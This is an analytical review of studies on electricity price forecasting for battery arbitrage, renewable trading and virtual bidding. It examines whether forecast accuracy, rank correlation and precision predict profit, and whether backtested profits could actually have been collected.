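In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Falezza (2026) argues that rank correlation, rather than MAE, determines how much a battery earns from intraday trading. Falezza measures rank correlation with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of time slots that the forecast puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, and tests the claim by simulating a 10 MWh battery in Germany from 2023 to 2025.

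| Forecast | MAE per MWh | Kendall's tau | Share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for the next eight hours, then day-ahead prices | €1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | €2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning | €2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Yesterday's intraday prices | €30.10 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

Despite the paper's title, MAE ranks the four forecasts in the same order as profit does. Kendall's tau does too, so the comparison can't show that either measure is better. None of the forecasts has an MAE between €2.75 and €30.10, the range where the choice between the two measures might matter.

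The test shows that extra accuracy can be worth very little once a forecast is good. The best forecast's MAE was less than half that of the machine-learning forecast, but Falezza estimates that using it would earn less than €9 a day more. The owner's choice of market mattered more. In the simulation, a megawatt reserved for stabilising the grid's frequency earned 6.5 times as much as a megawatt used for intraday trading. Falezza thinks better intraday trading could reduce that ratio to between two and four.

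Falezza also ran 24,000 simulations with artificial forecasts, made by mixing actual prices with random noise. The battery captured at least 97% of perfect-foresight profit when tau was above about 0.85 to 0.95. Two other ways of making the forecasts raised this threshold to between 0.95 and 0.99. All three good forecasts in the table had a tau below that higher range, yet each captured more than 99% of the profit, so none of these figures is a fixed pass mark for an operator.

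When storage wastes energy, a battery's operator needs to know how far apart the prices are as well as their order. The theory behind the threshold, that the order is enough, is therefore not quite right. Falezza's battery loses about 10% of the energy in each cycle, so buying at €50 and selling at €54 loses money, while buying at €50 and selling at €100 makes a good profit, even though the order of the prices is the same.

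### Better probabilities, lower profits

Forecasts of whole price distributions show a similar pattern. Nitka and Weron combined several such forecasts of German prices from June 2019 to December 2020. They gave the forecasts either equal weights or weights that a program kept adjusting to minimise the CRPS, the standard score for probability forecasts.

The most accurate combination used the adjusted weights and had a significantly better CRPS than every other combination. But the same forecasts earned more with equal weights. The adjusted weights also took about 500 times as long to compute, but still under 20 seconds for the whole test.

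When forecasts differed more in accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to earn more. Combinations built on a more flexible distribution had better CRPS values than those built on the normal distribution, and on average they earned more in total.

Nitka and Weron suggest that equal weights won because they gave better forecasts of the very lowest prices, which helped early in the pandemic. The CRPS averages the errors over all 99 percentiles of the forecast, but on a normal day the battery's owner used only the median, to choose the hours, and two other percentiles, as price limits. Better forecasts of the other 96 could not raise that day's profit.

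A trader might therefore choose a model by its recent accuracy in the percentiles and hours that matter. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, tested this with nine models and German prices up to 2023. Each day, they picked the model with the best score over the previous 30 days and used it to trade the next day. This is closer to a trader's problem than correlating scores and profits over the same period.

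Choosing models by their pinball loss in only the traded hours and percentiles earned no more than choosing them by the loss averaged over all hours and percentiles. Choosing them by coverage in the two traded hours earned the most per MWh. Coverage here means how often the market would have accepted both orders at the model's price limits.

But a forecaster can raise that coverage by exaggerating the uncertainty. Both studies use the price-limit strategy that Hirsch and Ziel criticised, so their results may reflect a flaw in the strategy as well as a weakness of the statistical scores.

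### When the price level matters

A battery operator in the day-ahead market compares forecast prices across hours, so the same error in every hour does little harm. In a continuous intraday market, a trader instead compares the forecast with prices already on offer.

Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, give an example in which a battery owner can buy power for one hour at €27 and sell it for a later hour at €63. A forecast predicts that the price for a different hour will rise to €65. The owner buys immediately but waits to sell, and gets €66. That makes a profit of €39, compared with €37 for an owner who took the first offer and later switched hours. If the forecast had been €80, the owner could have held out for a price that never came and then had to sell for less.

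In their simulations of the German market in 2023 and 2024, larger errors went with lower daily profits. Hirsch and colleagues contrast this with the weak correlations in day-ahead studies. But the comparison is partly between days rather than between models, as an invented example shows:

| | Forecast error | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy day | €5 | €100 |
| Model A, difficult day | €20 | €40 |
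| Model B, easy day | €6 | €110 |
| Model B, difficult day | €21 | €50 |

Across these four results, larger errors go with much lower profits. Yet model B has both the larger error and the higher profit on each day. A daily correlation between error and profit can therefore show that profits are lower on days when forecasts are worse, without showing which model an owner should use.

Using a forecast raised profits by up to 27% for two-hour batteries and 42% for four-hour batteries, compared with the same strategy without a forecast. It reduced profits for one-hour batteries, which put all their energy into one or two hours, so a single bad forecast lowered their profits more.

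The price level also matters to a virtual bidder. A spread forecast that is $10 too high in every hour can put the bidder on the wrong side of many trades, even if the forecast has a perfect rank correlation. The German battery results therefore don't show that a virtual bidder can ignore the size of the error.

### A live contest in Britain

The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition (HEFTCom2024) ranked forecasting and trading separately. From 20 February to 19 May 2024, teams submitted daily forecasts and bids for a group of British wind and solar farms with a capacity of about 3.6 gigawatts. The competition used live data, so teams could not train their models on the outcomes they were forecasting.

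The contest is only indirect evidence about price forecasts, because its forecasting prize was for predicting the farms' output, not prices. In *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 between forecasting and trading for the 24 teams with a final rank in both. Among the ten best forecasters it was 0.82, so a few very weak teams do not explain the result. However, teams with skilled forecasters probably had skilled traders too, which would strengthen the correlation even if accuracy earned no money.

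But accuracy was worth something, because the contest's rules charged for large misses. The organisers assumed that each surplus MWh in a half-hour would lower the team's balancing price by 7 pence, and each missing MWh would raise it by the same amount. If the miss is the actual output minus the quantity sold day-ahead, the revenue is

output × day-ahead price − miss × spread − 0.07 × miss².

The last term is a squared error, so doubling a miss from 100 MWh to 200 MWh raises its price-impact cost from £700 to £2,800. A team that simply sold its predicted output would therefore earn more on average by reducing its squared error, as long as its misses were unrelated to the spread.

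Browell and colleagues estimate that each 1 MWh reduction in a team's average pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months, with a 95% confidence interval of £110,000 to £250,000. They excluded the weakest forecasters and an outlier, the LSEG Power Team, which came sixth in forecasting but thirteenth in trading.

The middle term explains how two equally accurate forecasts could earn different amounts. When wind farms across Britain produce more than expected, the surplus pushes the balancing price down. A team that also forecast too little has to sell its surplus at that low price. The team Rnt mostly sold its median forecast and still came second in trading, one place higher than in forecasting. It used its own AI weather models, and Browell and colleagues suggest that its errors coincided less with the rest of the market's.

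A team could also miss on purpose. The most profitable quantity to sell day-ahead was

output + spread ÷ 0.14.

With a spread of +£7, this means selling 50 MWh more than the farms will produce, which earns £175 more than selling the exact output. Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) came third in trading without training a separate price model. They relied on the typical spread at each time of day, as they describe in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*.

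Only three teams gained more than £500,000 by departing from their median forecasts. According to Browell and colleagues, that was worth as much as improving the output forecast by more than 10%. The winner, SVK, one of the three, earned £88.9 million. Selling a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, and knowing the prices as well would have earned £105.2 million. Most of the money SVK missed therefore depended on the spread. SVK moved its bid in the right direction 56.0% of the time. Ihubex, another of the three, did so 57.5% of the time but finished seventh.

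## Does being right more often earn more money?

Ihubex, which finished seventh in the British contest, moved its bids in the right direction more often than the winner did. Traders still care about precision, the share of their signals that turn out to be right. A virtual bidder who acts on a false signal loses money and pays the trading cost as well, while one who misses a profitable hour only gives up a gain. A bidder with little capital can survive any number of missed hours but might not survive twenty false signals in a row.

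However, a trader can raise precision by trading very rarely. Precision also leaves out how much each bet wins or loses, and without those amounts a trader can't tell whether 60% precision is good or bad.

### Two meanings of precision

Suppose a model predicts ten hours in which the real-time price will jump and push the spread below −$40. The trader buys 1 MWh day-ahead for each hour, at a cost of $5 per bet.

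| Actual spread | Number of hours | Total profit after costs |
|---|---|---|
| −$80 | 3 | $225 |
| −$6 | 5 | $5 |
| +$10 | 2 | −$30 |

The spread was negative in eight of the ten hours, so 80% of the bets were on the right side. But only three of the ten predicted jumps happened, which is a precision of 30%. A researcher could reasonably call either figure the model's precision.

The trader made $200, earning $225 in the three jump hours and losing $25 over the other seven. If the spread had been −$6 in the three jump hours as well, the trader would have lost $22, although 80% of the bets would still have been on the right side. The share of correct jumps would differ between the two cases, but it counts the five hours at −$6 as failures even though they made a little money.

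### The break-even precision

Let p be the share of bets on the right side, W the average gain on those bets, L the average loss on the others and c the cost of each bet. A right bet earns W − c and a wrong one loses L + c, so the average profit per bet is

p × (W − c) − (1 − p) × (L + c) = p × (W + L) − L − c.

This is zero when

p = (L + c) ÷ (W + L).

It is the same threshold as in Granger and Pesaran's problem with two outcomes, except that it uses average gains and losses and lists the trading cost separately. Two invented traders show how far the break-even point can move:

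| | Small gains, large losses | Large gains, small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, W | $12 | $60 |
| Average loss, L | $40 | $12 |
| Cost per bet, c | $5 | $5 |
| Break-even precision | 87% | 24% |
| Trader's actual precision | 80% | 30% |
| Average profit per bet | −$3.40 | +$4.60 |

The first trader is right four times out of five and loses money. The second is wrong in most hours and makes money.

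A trader who is right half the time breaks even only if the average gain exceeds the average loss by exactly twice the trading cost, so 50% is not a natural pass mark. If right bets gain $20, wrong ones lose $20 and each bet costs $5 to trade, the trader has to be right 62.5% of the time to break even.

Under the same formula, each extra percentage point of precision adds (W + L) ÷ 100 to the average profit per bet if W and L stay the same. That is 52 cents for the first trader and 72 cents for the second.

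But W and L often change when precision does. Suppose the first trader has placed 100 bets and lost $340, then adds 50 bets in calm hours that each gain $1 before costs. Precision rises from 80% to just under 87%, slightly above the old break-even point. The loss still grows to $540, because each new bet gains $1 and costs $5. The small gains also lower W to $7.77, which raises the break-even point to 94%.

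The formula also applies to predicted jumps if W is the average gain when the jump happens and L is the average loss when it doesn't. In the ten-hour example, the trader gained an average of $1.43 before costs in the seven hours without a jump, so L is −$1.43 and the break-even precision is under 5%. The break-even point for being on the right side is 34%, and someone who compared the model's 30% precision on jumps with that figure would reject a profitable model.

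### Choosing a market in Germany and Poland

Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron (2019), in *Day-Ahead vs. Intraday*, tested whether a higher share of correct signs brought more income. They simulated a small renewable generator that sold 1 MWh every hour in 2017. The day before delivery, it chose between the day-ahead market and a later one (intraday in Germany, balancing in Poland). They measured how much more it earned than it would have by always selling day-ahead, so choosing the later market was in effect a bet on a negative spread.

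Some of their models were regressions that predicted the two prices or the spread. Others were probit models, which estimate the probability that the later price will be higher. Each type came in a version that chose a market separately for every hour and a version that made one choice for the whole day. The daily versions earned the most in Germany:

| Daily model, Germany | Share of correct choices | Extra income in 2017 |
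|---|---|---|
| Most profitable probit | 50.1% | €3,100 |
| Second most profitable probit | 50.4% | €3,016 |
| Most accurate probit | 54.2% | At most €2,880 |
| Regression on the two prices | 53.4% | €2,372 |

The shares for the daily models all match whole numbers of days out of 365, so they appear to count days rather than hours. If so, the most profitable model was right on 183 days and the most accurate on 198. That difference is small, and the order could easily have been different in another year. But in 2017 the generator would have earned more by following the model that was right less often.

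The regression in the last row is an even clearer case. On the days when it selected the intraday market, the intraday price was higher only 48.9% of the time, yet those trades earned €2,372 in total. Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron explain that most German spreads were close to zero and a few large ones produced most of the income.

The sums were small, since €3,100 over the year's 8,760 MWh is about 35 cents per MWh before trading costs. They are also somewhat inflated, because the tables show the best of many versions and use a probability threshold that did well in the test year itself.

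In Poland, the balancing price was on average about 7 złoty per MWh higher than the day-ahead price over 2016 and 2017. A generator that always sold in the balancing market would have been right in 51.2% of hours in 2017 and earned an extra 82,576 złoty, or about €19,400. A generator that followed the most accurate hourly model would have been right in 53.2% of hours but earned at most an extra 73,718 złoty. It would have avoided more of the hours when the balancing price was lower, but it must also have missed some when the balancing price was much higher.

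The Polish results are mixed, though. Among the daily models, the one that chose correctly most often, 57.3% of the time, also earned the most. It made 84,191 złoty, 2% more than always selling in the balancing market.

The probit models worked best when the generator chose the later market at a fairly low predicted probability of a higher price, around 40% in Germany and 30% in Poland. Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron suggest that the Polish models underestimated the probability. But a low threshold can also make sense when the probabilities are accurate, if the average gain is larger than the average loss. By the break-even formula, with no trading cost, the right threshold is 40% if the average gain is 1.5 times the average loss, and 30% if it is about 2.3 times.

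### Predicting rare spikes on Long Island

Precision in the second sense matters most to a bidder who trades only when a model predicts an unusually large spread, or spike. *Foreseeing the worst* (2022), by Galarneau-Vincent, Gauthier and Godin, estimates the probability of a spike in New York's Long Island zone. Its models separated spike hours from other hours very well on past data, and the choice of learning algorithm made little difference. In a trading exercise, strategies based on the predicted probabilities made consistent profits.

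The trading exercise matters because, when spikes are rare, a model can distinguish spike hours from other hours well and still have low precision, meaning that few of the spikes it predicts occur. Suppose a model catches 80% of spikes and gives a false alarm in 5% of other hours. If the trader gains $60 on each spike, loses $12 on each false alarm and pays $5 per bet, about 24% of the predicted spikes must occur for the trader to break even.

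| In 1,000 hours | Spikes in 2% of hours | Spikes in 1% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes caught | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49 | About 50 |
| Precision | 25% | 14% |
| Profit | $47 | About −$400 |

The model is equally good at telling spikes from ordinary hours in both columns. The trader loses money in the second column because there are half as many spikes to catch and just as many false alarms. A bidder who uses a model from a volatile year in a calm one could lose money for the same reason, even if the model hasn't changed.

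### When to stay out

A bidder can decline to bet when the evidence for a prediction is weak. This is called abstention, and the break-even formula shows when it is more profitable than betting.

Suppose positive spreads average $20, negative ones average $60 and each bet costs $5. Selling day-ahead gains $20 if the spread is positive and loses $60 if it is negative, so it makes money on average only if the probability of a positive spread is above (60 + 5) ÷ 80, or 81%. Buying has the opposite payoffs, so it makes money on average if the probability of a negative spread is above (20 + 5) ÷ 80, or 31%. The bidder should therefore buy when the probability of a positive spread is below 69%, sell when it is above 81% and stay out in between. A symmetric rule, such as requiring 65% confidence in either direction, would allow sales that lose money on average and rule out some profitable purchases.

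If trading cost nothing, both thresholds would be 75% and the bidder would never stay out. A trader who knows the true probabilities and cares only about average profit would abstain only because of trading costs. Real traders also have reason to abstain because their probabilities are only estimates and they might not be able to afford an occasional large loss.

Heiser and colleagues use separate thresholds of this kind for their Danish wind farm. They can tune these thresholds to maximise either the average profit or the average result in the worst 5% of hours. The scores from their classifier are not true probabilities, so a threshold of 0.65 doesn't mean a 65% probability. When the farm bets, a second model, a linear formula for each direction, calculates how far to move the offer from the farm's forecast output.

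They tested the method on a 7.2 MW wind farm, with and without a 3.6 MW electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen. For each of 22 test weeks, they trained the models on four months of data and tuned them on the following month. The data run from April 2025 to February 2026, so the test weeks cover only autumn and winter.

In western Denmark, the plant with the electrolyser earned about 7% more than it would have by always offering its forecast output. It was right in almost exactly half of its bets:

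| Hours | Share of all hours | Average profit when offering the forecast | Change with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the right side | 19.5% | €182.9 | +116.7% |
| Bet on the wrong side | 19.6% | €231.7 | −57.3% |
| All hours, including those with no bet | 100% | €223.0 | +6.9% |

These percentages imply that a right bet gained about €213 on average and a wrong one lost about €133. Excluding trading costs, the plant needed a precision of 133 ÷ (213 + 133), or 38%, to break even. Its precision was 50%, well above that.

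With the correct sign in every hour, and bid sizes learned in the same way, the plant would still have earned 87.6% more than by offering its forecast. Smaller improvements in precision would also have earned more, as long as the extra correct bets were as large as the existing ones. At the actual average gain and loss, one more percentage point of precision would have added about €3.50 for each hour with a bet.

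Demanding stronger evidence before selling more than the forecast improved the worst results, whatever weight the bid-size model gave to risk, but demanding it before selling less tended to make them worse. This fits the Danish spreads, which are usually positive but occasionally very negative. Average profit was highest with moderate thresholds, around 0.35 and 0.65, so the plant earned less on average when it bet on weak evidence or waited for very strong evidence.

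The size of the bets also mattered. When the farm followed the classifier but always moved its bid to the maximum or minimum, average profit was about 3% higher than with the learned bid sizes. But the learned sizes improved the average result in the worst 5% of hours by 86%. Neither average profit nor precision measures this difference in risk.

### Where abstention did not help

Even with the thresholds, the extra 7% came with more risk. The plant's average result in the worst 5% of hours was 19% worse than if it had always offered its forecast.

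The method also did worse when the market changed. Heiser and colleagues measured how much each test week differed from the training data. The largest gains mostly came in weeks that resembled the training data, and in the weeks that differed most, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. In one such week, the Danish wind farm without an electrolyser lost roughly all the profit it would have made by offering its forecast. A classifier can be confident and wrong when conditions are new, and a confidence threshold doesn't prevent those bets. Heiser and colleagues suggest adding a second check that stops the farm from betting when conditions differ too much from the training data.

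Errors in the official forecasts of demand, wind and solar power reduced the gains too. The plant earned 9.2% extra in the half of hours when these forecasts were more accurate and 4.7% extra in the other half. A trader can't sort hours this way in advance, because the size of the error is known only after the bid.

The results with the electrolyser also assume, generously, that the plant knows the balancing price and its own wind output when it decides how much hydrogen to make. With that knowledge it earned €238.3 an hour, compared with €219.9 for the wind farm alone. When it used the previous hour's balancing price as its forecast instead, it earned €215.8, so adding the electrolyser reduced the profit.

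However, this assumption doesn't explain the gain from betting. The electrolyser's best schedule depends on the balancing price and the price of hydrogen, not on the day-ahead bid. Knowing the balancing price therefore adds the same amount to the plant's profit whether it bets or offers its forecast, and betting still earns about €15 an hour more.

A battery operator can avoid some trades by setting price limits on its bids, because the market rejects an order when the price falls outside its limit. Maciejowska and colleagues tested the hybrid Factor-QRA forecasts and found that bids with limits earned more per MWh than bids without them. The battery also traded less, which lowers running costs and slows wear but can reduce total profit.

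### What precision adds once profit is known

If a trader knows the profit from a set of bets, precision adds no information about whether they made money. The profit is the number of bets multiplied by (p × (W + L) − L − c), so it is positive exactly when precision, p, is above the break-even point for those bets. Precision is useful for seeing how the trader made the money.

Two invented strategies each place 100 bets at $5 and earn $460:

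| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 80% |
| Average gain, W | $60 | $15 |
| Average loss, L | $12 | $12 |
| Total profit | $460 | $460 |
| Profit without five of the winning bets | $185 | $410 |
| Chance that a given run of ten bets all lose | 2.8% | About one in ten million |

The last two rows assume that all winning bets are the same size and that results are independent of each other. The trader using A needs enough money and patience to sit through long losing runs. Missing five winning trades because of a late bid or a computer fault would cut that trader's profit by 60%, compared with about 11% for the trader using B.

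Strategy A may still be a good one, and dropping its less precise bets could be a mistake, because in one New York strategy the less precise side earned the most. A trader should therefore calculate precision separately for selling and buying and compare each figure with its own break-even point.

The breakdown also helps explain a fall in profits. If strategy B's precision drops from 80% to 65% while its average gain and loss stay the same, the model has become worse at picking the right side, and retraining may help. If precision stays at 80% but the average gain falls from $15 to $9, the spreads have become too small to cover the costs, and the trader should raise the threshold for placing a bet or stop trading.

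## Could the profit in a backtest have been collected?

A backtest can show a profit without anyone having placed a bid. To collect that profit, a trader would have needed the same data before the bidding deadline and enough collateral. The backtest would also have to use the prices at which the market actually settles bids, and the bids would have to leave the market price almost unchanged. The Texas study by Wang and colleagues and the New York study by Hubert and colleagues give a sense of how much these conditions matter.

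### A price at which nobody can trade

Wang and colleagues calculate profit from the spread in the system lambda. The system lambda is only the energy component of the price at each location, according to ERCOT's *Section 2* (2024), the definitions chapter of the Texas market rules.

Virtual bids settle at a different price. Under ERCOT's *Section 4* (2026), which covers the day-ahead market, traders must name a settlement point in every bid, which can be a power plant's connection to the grid, a load zone or a trading hub. The trader pays or receives the day-ahead price at that point, and the position reverses at the real-time price there. Both prices include congestion. According to ERCOT's *Settlement* (2026), a training course, the real-time price also includes an adder for the effect of the operator's reliability measures on energy prices.

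An invented example shows how congestion can change the result of buying 1 MWh day-ahead at a trading cost of $5:

| | Day-ahead | Real-time | Spread | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System lambda | $60 | $80 | −$20 | $15 |
| Congestion at the hub | +$4 | −$12 | | |
| Hub price | $64 | $68 | −$4 | −$1 |

The system lambda forecast was correct, but the trader lost a dollar. With different congestion, the trader could have earned more than $15, so using the system lambda doesn't always overstate profit.

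The error may be small in most hours. Hubert and colleagues found that spreads in any two of ERCOT's four load zones had a correlation of at least 0.978 from 2018 to 2025, so congestion would rarely turn a very large spread into a loss. But a few very large spreads can keep a correlation high even if the zones often differ by several dollars. The best strategy in the Texas study earned an average of $8.44 a day, so differences of that size could matter. Hubert and colleagues avoid the problem in their own Texas test by using the price in the West load zone, where a trader can place a bid.

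### What the trader knew at the deadline

Texas bids are due at 10 a.m. on the day before delivery. ERCOT updates its wind forecast every hour, for each of the next 168 hours. Between the bidding deadline and 5 p.m. on the day of delivery, it makes 31 updates to its forecast for 6 p.m. that day. If a database keeps only the latest version, a researcher who uses that version in a backtest will give the model more than a day of weather information that no bidder had.

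Wang and colleagues say they used only information available when bids were due, but they do not say when ERCOT issued the demand, wind and solar forecasts that were the model's main inputs. Readers therefore cannot check whether those forecasts were available in time.

In the Danish wind farm study, betting on the spread added about twice as much to profit in the hours when official forecasts were more accurate. A backtest that used later, more accurate forecasts might therefore show a much larger gain than a bidder could have made.

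The New York study may contain an error of this kind. Hubert and colleagues give the bidding deadline as 5 a.m. on the day before delivery, but their inputs include the spread 24 hours before the hour being predicted. A bid for 6 p.m. on 24 June was due at 5 a.m. on 23 June, thirteen hours before that day's 6 p.m. spread was known. The same problem affects every delivery hour from 5 a.m. onwards, or 19 of the 24. The spread from 48 hours earlier, which they also use, would have been available.

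Hubert and colleagues state that all their inputs were available before the deadline, so they may have described the 24-hour input imprecisely. If they used it as described, the forecast relied on information that a bidder could not have had in time. They do not report results without this input, so its effect on profit is unknown.

### The collateral behind a bid that always clears

Wang and colleagues assume that every bid clears. The Texas rules make this realistic, since a seller can offer at −$250 per MWh and a buyer can bid the day-ahead cap of $5,000, and both then trade at the market price. As a last resort, ERCOT can remove bids, starting with the most recently submitted, if the auction would otherwise not finish by 7 p.m.

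A bid at the cap needs a lot of collateral, however. Under the rules of July 2026, the amount for each MWh of a purchase is

P + e × (bid price − P).

P is the 85th percentile of the price for that hour over the previous 30 days, or the bid price if that is lower. The factor e lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the trader's sales offset their purchases. ERCOT calculates a ratio for each of the previous 30 days and sets e at the 95th percentile of those ratios. The ratio is 1 on days when the trader buys without selling, and also on days when they buy nothing.

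The most profitable strategy in the Texas study trades only in hour 19. It never buys and sells on the same day, so its ratio is always 1. Under the standard formula, the trader must then cover the full bid price. For a 1 MWh bid at the cap, that is $5,000, about twice the $2,482 the strategy earned in 42 weeks. ERCOT rejects the bid if it exceeds the trader's credit limit.

A seller needs far less. With the standard settings, a seller who offers at −$250 has to cover the 90th percentile of the amount by which the real-time price exceeded the day-ahead price in that hour over the previous 30 days. If that figure is $20, the seller needs $20 per MWh.

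The buyer could bid $200 instead of $5,000 and need only $200 in collateral, but the bid would fail whenever the day-ahead price was above $200. Losing those purchases might be an advantage, because a trader who expects a real-time price of $80 and pays $5 to trade has no reason to buy above $75. Either way, the backtest would have to check whether each bid would have cleared.

The minimum bid in Texas is 1 MW, which rules out some of the other strategies that Wang and colleagues test. These split the daily 1 MWh across several hours, so a trader who chose four hours would have to bid 0.25 MW in each. To trade in all 24 hours, the trader would have to buy or sell at least 24 MWh a day, which would require $120,000 in collateral if these were all purchases at the cap. The hour-19 strategy meets the minimum because it puts the whole MWh in one hour.

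### Costs that rise on the best days

Wang and colleagues charge a flat $5 per MWh for uplift, but actual uplift varies from day to day with the payments the operator has to make to generators.

Suppose uplift is $2 per MWh on nine days and $32 on the tenth, when the grid is under stress. A trader who buys 1 MWh every day pays $50 in total, the same as in a backtest that charges the average of $5 per MWh. But a trader who bids only when a large spread looks likely might trade only on the tenth day. That trader would pay $32, so the backtest would overstate the profit by $27.

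The hour-19 strategy in Texas could still be profitable at a moderately higher cost. If it traded on all 294 days of the test, the average cost would have to rise from $5 to $13.44 per MWh to eliminate its profit. If it traded less often, the break-even cost would be even higher. The risk is that uplift was highest on the few days when the strategy earned the most.

German rules can also prevent a trader from collecting a profit. Narajewski and Ziel point out in *Optimal bidding in hourly and quarter-hourly electricity price auctions* (2022) that market participants in Germany must avoid imbalances and may not speculate against the balancing price. A German wind farm therefore could not use a strategy like the Danish one, which deliberately sells more or less than the farm expects to produce.

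### How a large bid moves the price

A strategy that earns a few dollars a day on 1 MWh is useful only if the trader can place much larger bids. But buying more electricity day-ahead raises the day-ahead price, and selling more lowers it.

Hubert and colleagues estimate this effect in New York from the bid stack, all the offers to sell and bids to buy in the day-ahead auction, ordered by price. They take the actual bids for an hour, add 1,000 MWh of demand and calculate the new clearing price. They repeat this for the ten hours with the largest price spikes in each season, separately for peak and off-peak times, and average the results.

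In summer peak hours from 2015 to 2019, the extra demand raised the price by $34.64 per MWh, or about 3.5 cents for each MWh bought. From 2022 to 2025, the increase was $46.48. Selling had its largest effect in winter peak hours, when 1,000 MWh of sales lowered the price by $114.89 per MWh in the earlier period. These figures probably overstate the impact in ordinary hours, because supply curves tend to be steepest when prices spike. Hubert and colleagues chose hours with price spikes to keep their trades cautious.

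A bid also changes congestion and transmission losses in its own zone. For Long Island, Hubert and colleagues set this local impact at 5 cents per MWh bought. That figure is also cautious, because their regressions gave 1.8 cents for summer peak hours and 4.3 cents for winter.

Suppose a trader buys only on Long Island, where purchases gained an average of $38.12 per MWh in the years used to choose the model's settings. The expected spread is therefore −$38.12. The total price impact is 3.46 + 5 = 8.46 cents for each MWh bought. It raises the price of the whole purchase, so the cost of the impact grows with the square of the quantity q:

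expected profit = 38.12 × q − 0.0846 × q².

Profit is highest when another MWh would add as much to the cost of the impact as it would earn:

q = 38.12 ÷ (2 × 0.0846) ≈ 225 MWh.

| Quantity bought | Profit without price impact | Cost of price impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MWh | $38 | $0.08 | $38 |
| 100 MWh | $3,812 | $846 | $2,966 |
| 225 MWh | $8,577 | $4,283 | $4,294 |
| 350 MWh | $13,342 | $10,364 | $2,979 |
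| 450 MWh | $17,154 | $17,132 | $23 |

At the most profitable trade size, price impact halves the trader's profit, whatever the expected spread, as long as the price rises linearly with the quantity. For a 450 MWh trade, a backtest that ignored price impact would show a profit of more than $17,000, but the trader would barely break even. With a trading cost of $5 per MWh, the most profitable size falls to 196 MWh and the expected profit to about $3,240.

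This calculation assumes that the purchase does not affect the real-time price. But higher day-ahead demand can lead the operator to schedule more power plants, which would tend to lower the real-time price at which the trader sells and reduce the profit further.

Narajewski and Ziel studied traders who divide large volumes between Germany's hourly day-ahead auction and its quarter-hourly intraday auction. Using the actual supply and demand curves, they found it far more profitable for traders to limit their own effect on prices than to trade on predicted differences between the two auctions' prices.

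An example with invented numbers shows why. A seller has 400 MWh, and each MWh sold lowers the price by 2 cents in one auction and 6 cents in the other. If both prices start at €50, the seller loses €3,200 to the falling price by selling everything in the first auction. Selling 300 MWh there and 100 MWh in the second reduces that loss to €2,400, a saving of €800. Now suppose the seller correctly predicts that the second auction's price will start €2 higher. The best response is to move another 12.5 MWh to that auction, which adds only €12.50 to the seller's income.

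### Four years of simulated trading in New York

Hubert and colleagues trained their models on data from 2015 to 2019, used 2020 and 2021 to choose the settings, and tested the strategy on 2022 to 2025. Each of New York's eleven zones has two classifiers. One estimates the probability that the spread will be +$5 or more, which is a signal to sell, and the other estimates the probability that it will be −$30 or less, which is a signal to buy. Both are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The inputs cover demand forecasts, past forecasting errors and past spreads in every zone, along with the season and type of day. Neural networks and other flexible models did not consistently earn more.

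The strategy trades only if the probability is above a high threshold, which on Long Island is 70% for selling and 90% for buying. Hubert and colleagues also dropped signals that had lost money on average in 2020 and 2021. They then calculated the best position in all the zones together, using the average gain in those two years as the expected gain from each signal.

The strategy earned $5.76 million after price impact:

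| Year | Virtual demand | Virtual supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $915,000 | −$201,000 | $714,000 |
| 2023 | $336,000 | −$94,000 | $243,000 |
| 2024 | −$186,000 | $296,000 | $110,000 |
| 2025 | $5,830,000 | −$1,137,000 | $4,693,000 |
| All years | $6,896,000 | −$1,136,000 | $5,760,000 |

Virtual demand earned all the money, and purchases on Long Island alone made $6.0 million. The strategy sometimes sold in one zone solely to offset purchases in another, which reduces the impact on the system-wide price. But when Hubert and colleagues group the trades by the direction the model predicted, trades on signals to buy earned about $5.1 million and trades on signals to sell earned about $0.7 million.

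Profit rose to $7.75 million in a variant that never trades against the predicted direction. But this result comes from the test years, so a trader in 2022 could have chosen that variant only if it had also performed better on earlier data.

The profit came from virtual demand, even though its average precision across the zones was only 0.30, compared with 0.77 for virtual supply. On Long Island, only 154 of the 571 purchases (27%) coincided with a spread of −$30 or less, and only 41% were in the right direction. The purchases were profitable because the correct ones gained far more than the others lost. Recall was around 4% to 5% for both virtual demand and virtual supply, so the strategy missed nearly all the spreads it was trying to predict.

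The predicted probabilities were also far too high. The strategy bought only when the model put the chance of a spike on Long Island at 90% or more, yet a spike followed just 27% of the time. A trader who used the probabilities to calculate expected profit would have badly overestimated it. Hubert and colleagues avoid this by basing the size of each trade on the average gain from past signals.

Much of the profit came from a heatwave on 24 June 2025. The quantities and Long Island spreads that Hubert and colleagues list for that day imply a profit of about $1.87 million, roughly a third of the four-year total. The hours starting at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. contributed about $1.3 million of this, with spreads of −$3,726 and −$4,373. (How far such a concentrated profit can show skill is a statistical question for the next section.)

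The day-ahead market could have absorbed these trades. Hubert and colleagues added each hour's net purchase, between 73 and 164 MWh, to the actual bid stack and found that it would have raised the price by $1.42 to $6.57. In six of the seven hours, the increase was smaller than their model had assumed. The effect on the real-time price is less certain. If the purchases had led the operator to schedule enough extra generation to lower the 6 p.m. real-time price by $100, the profit for that hour would have been about $16,000 lower.

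The study does not deduct fees or uplift. The average positions and active hours in each zone imply total trading of about 147,000 MWh, so the strategy earned about $39 per MWh. New York's fee of 10.66 cents per MWh would have totaled less than $16,000 over the four years. Even a cost of $5 per MWh would have taken $736,000, or 13% of the profit. Trading costs are therefore a smaller concern than the possible use of spreads from after the deadline.

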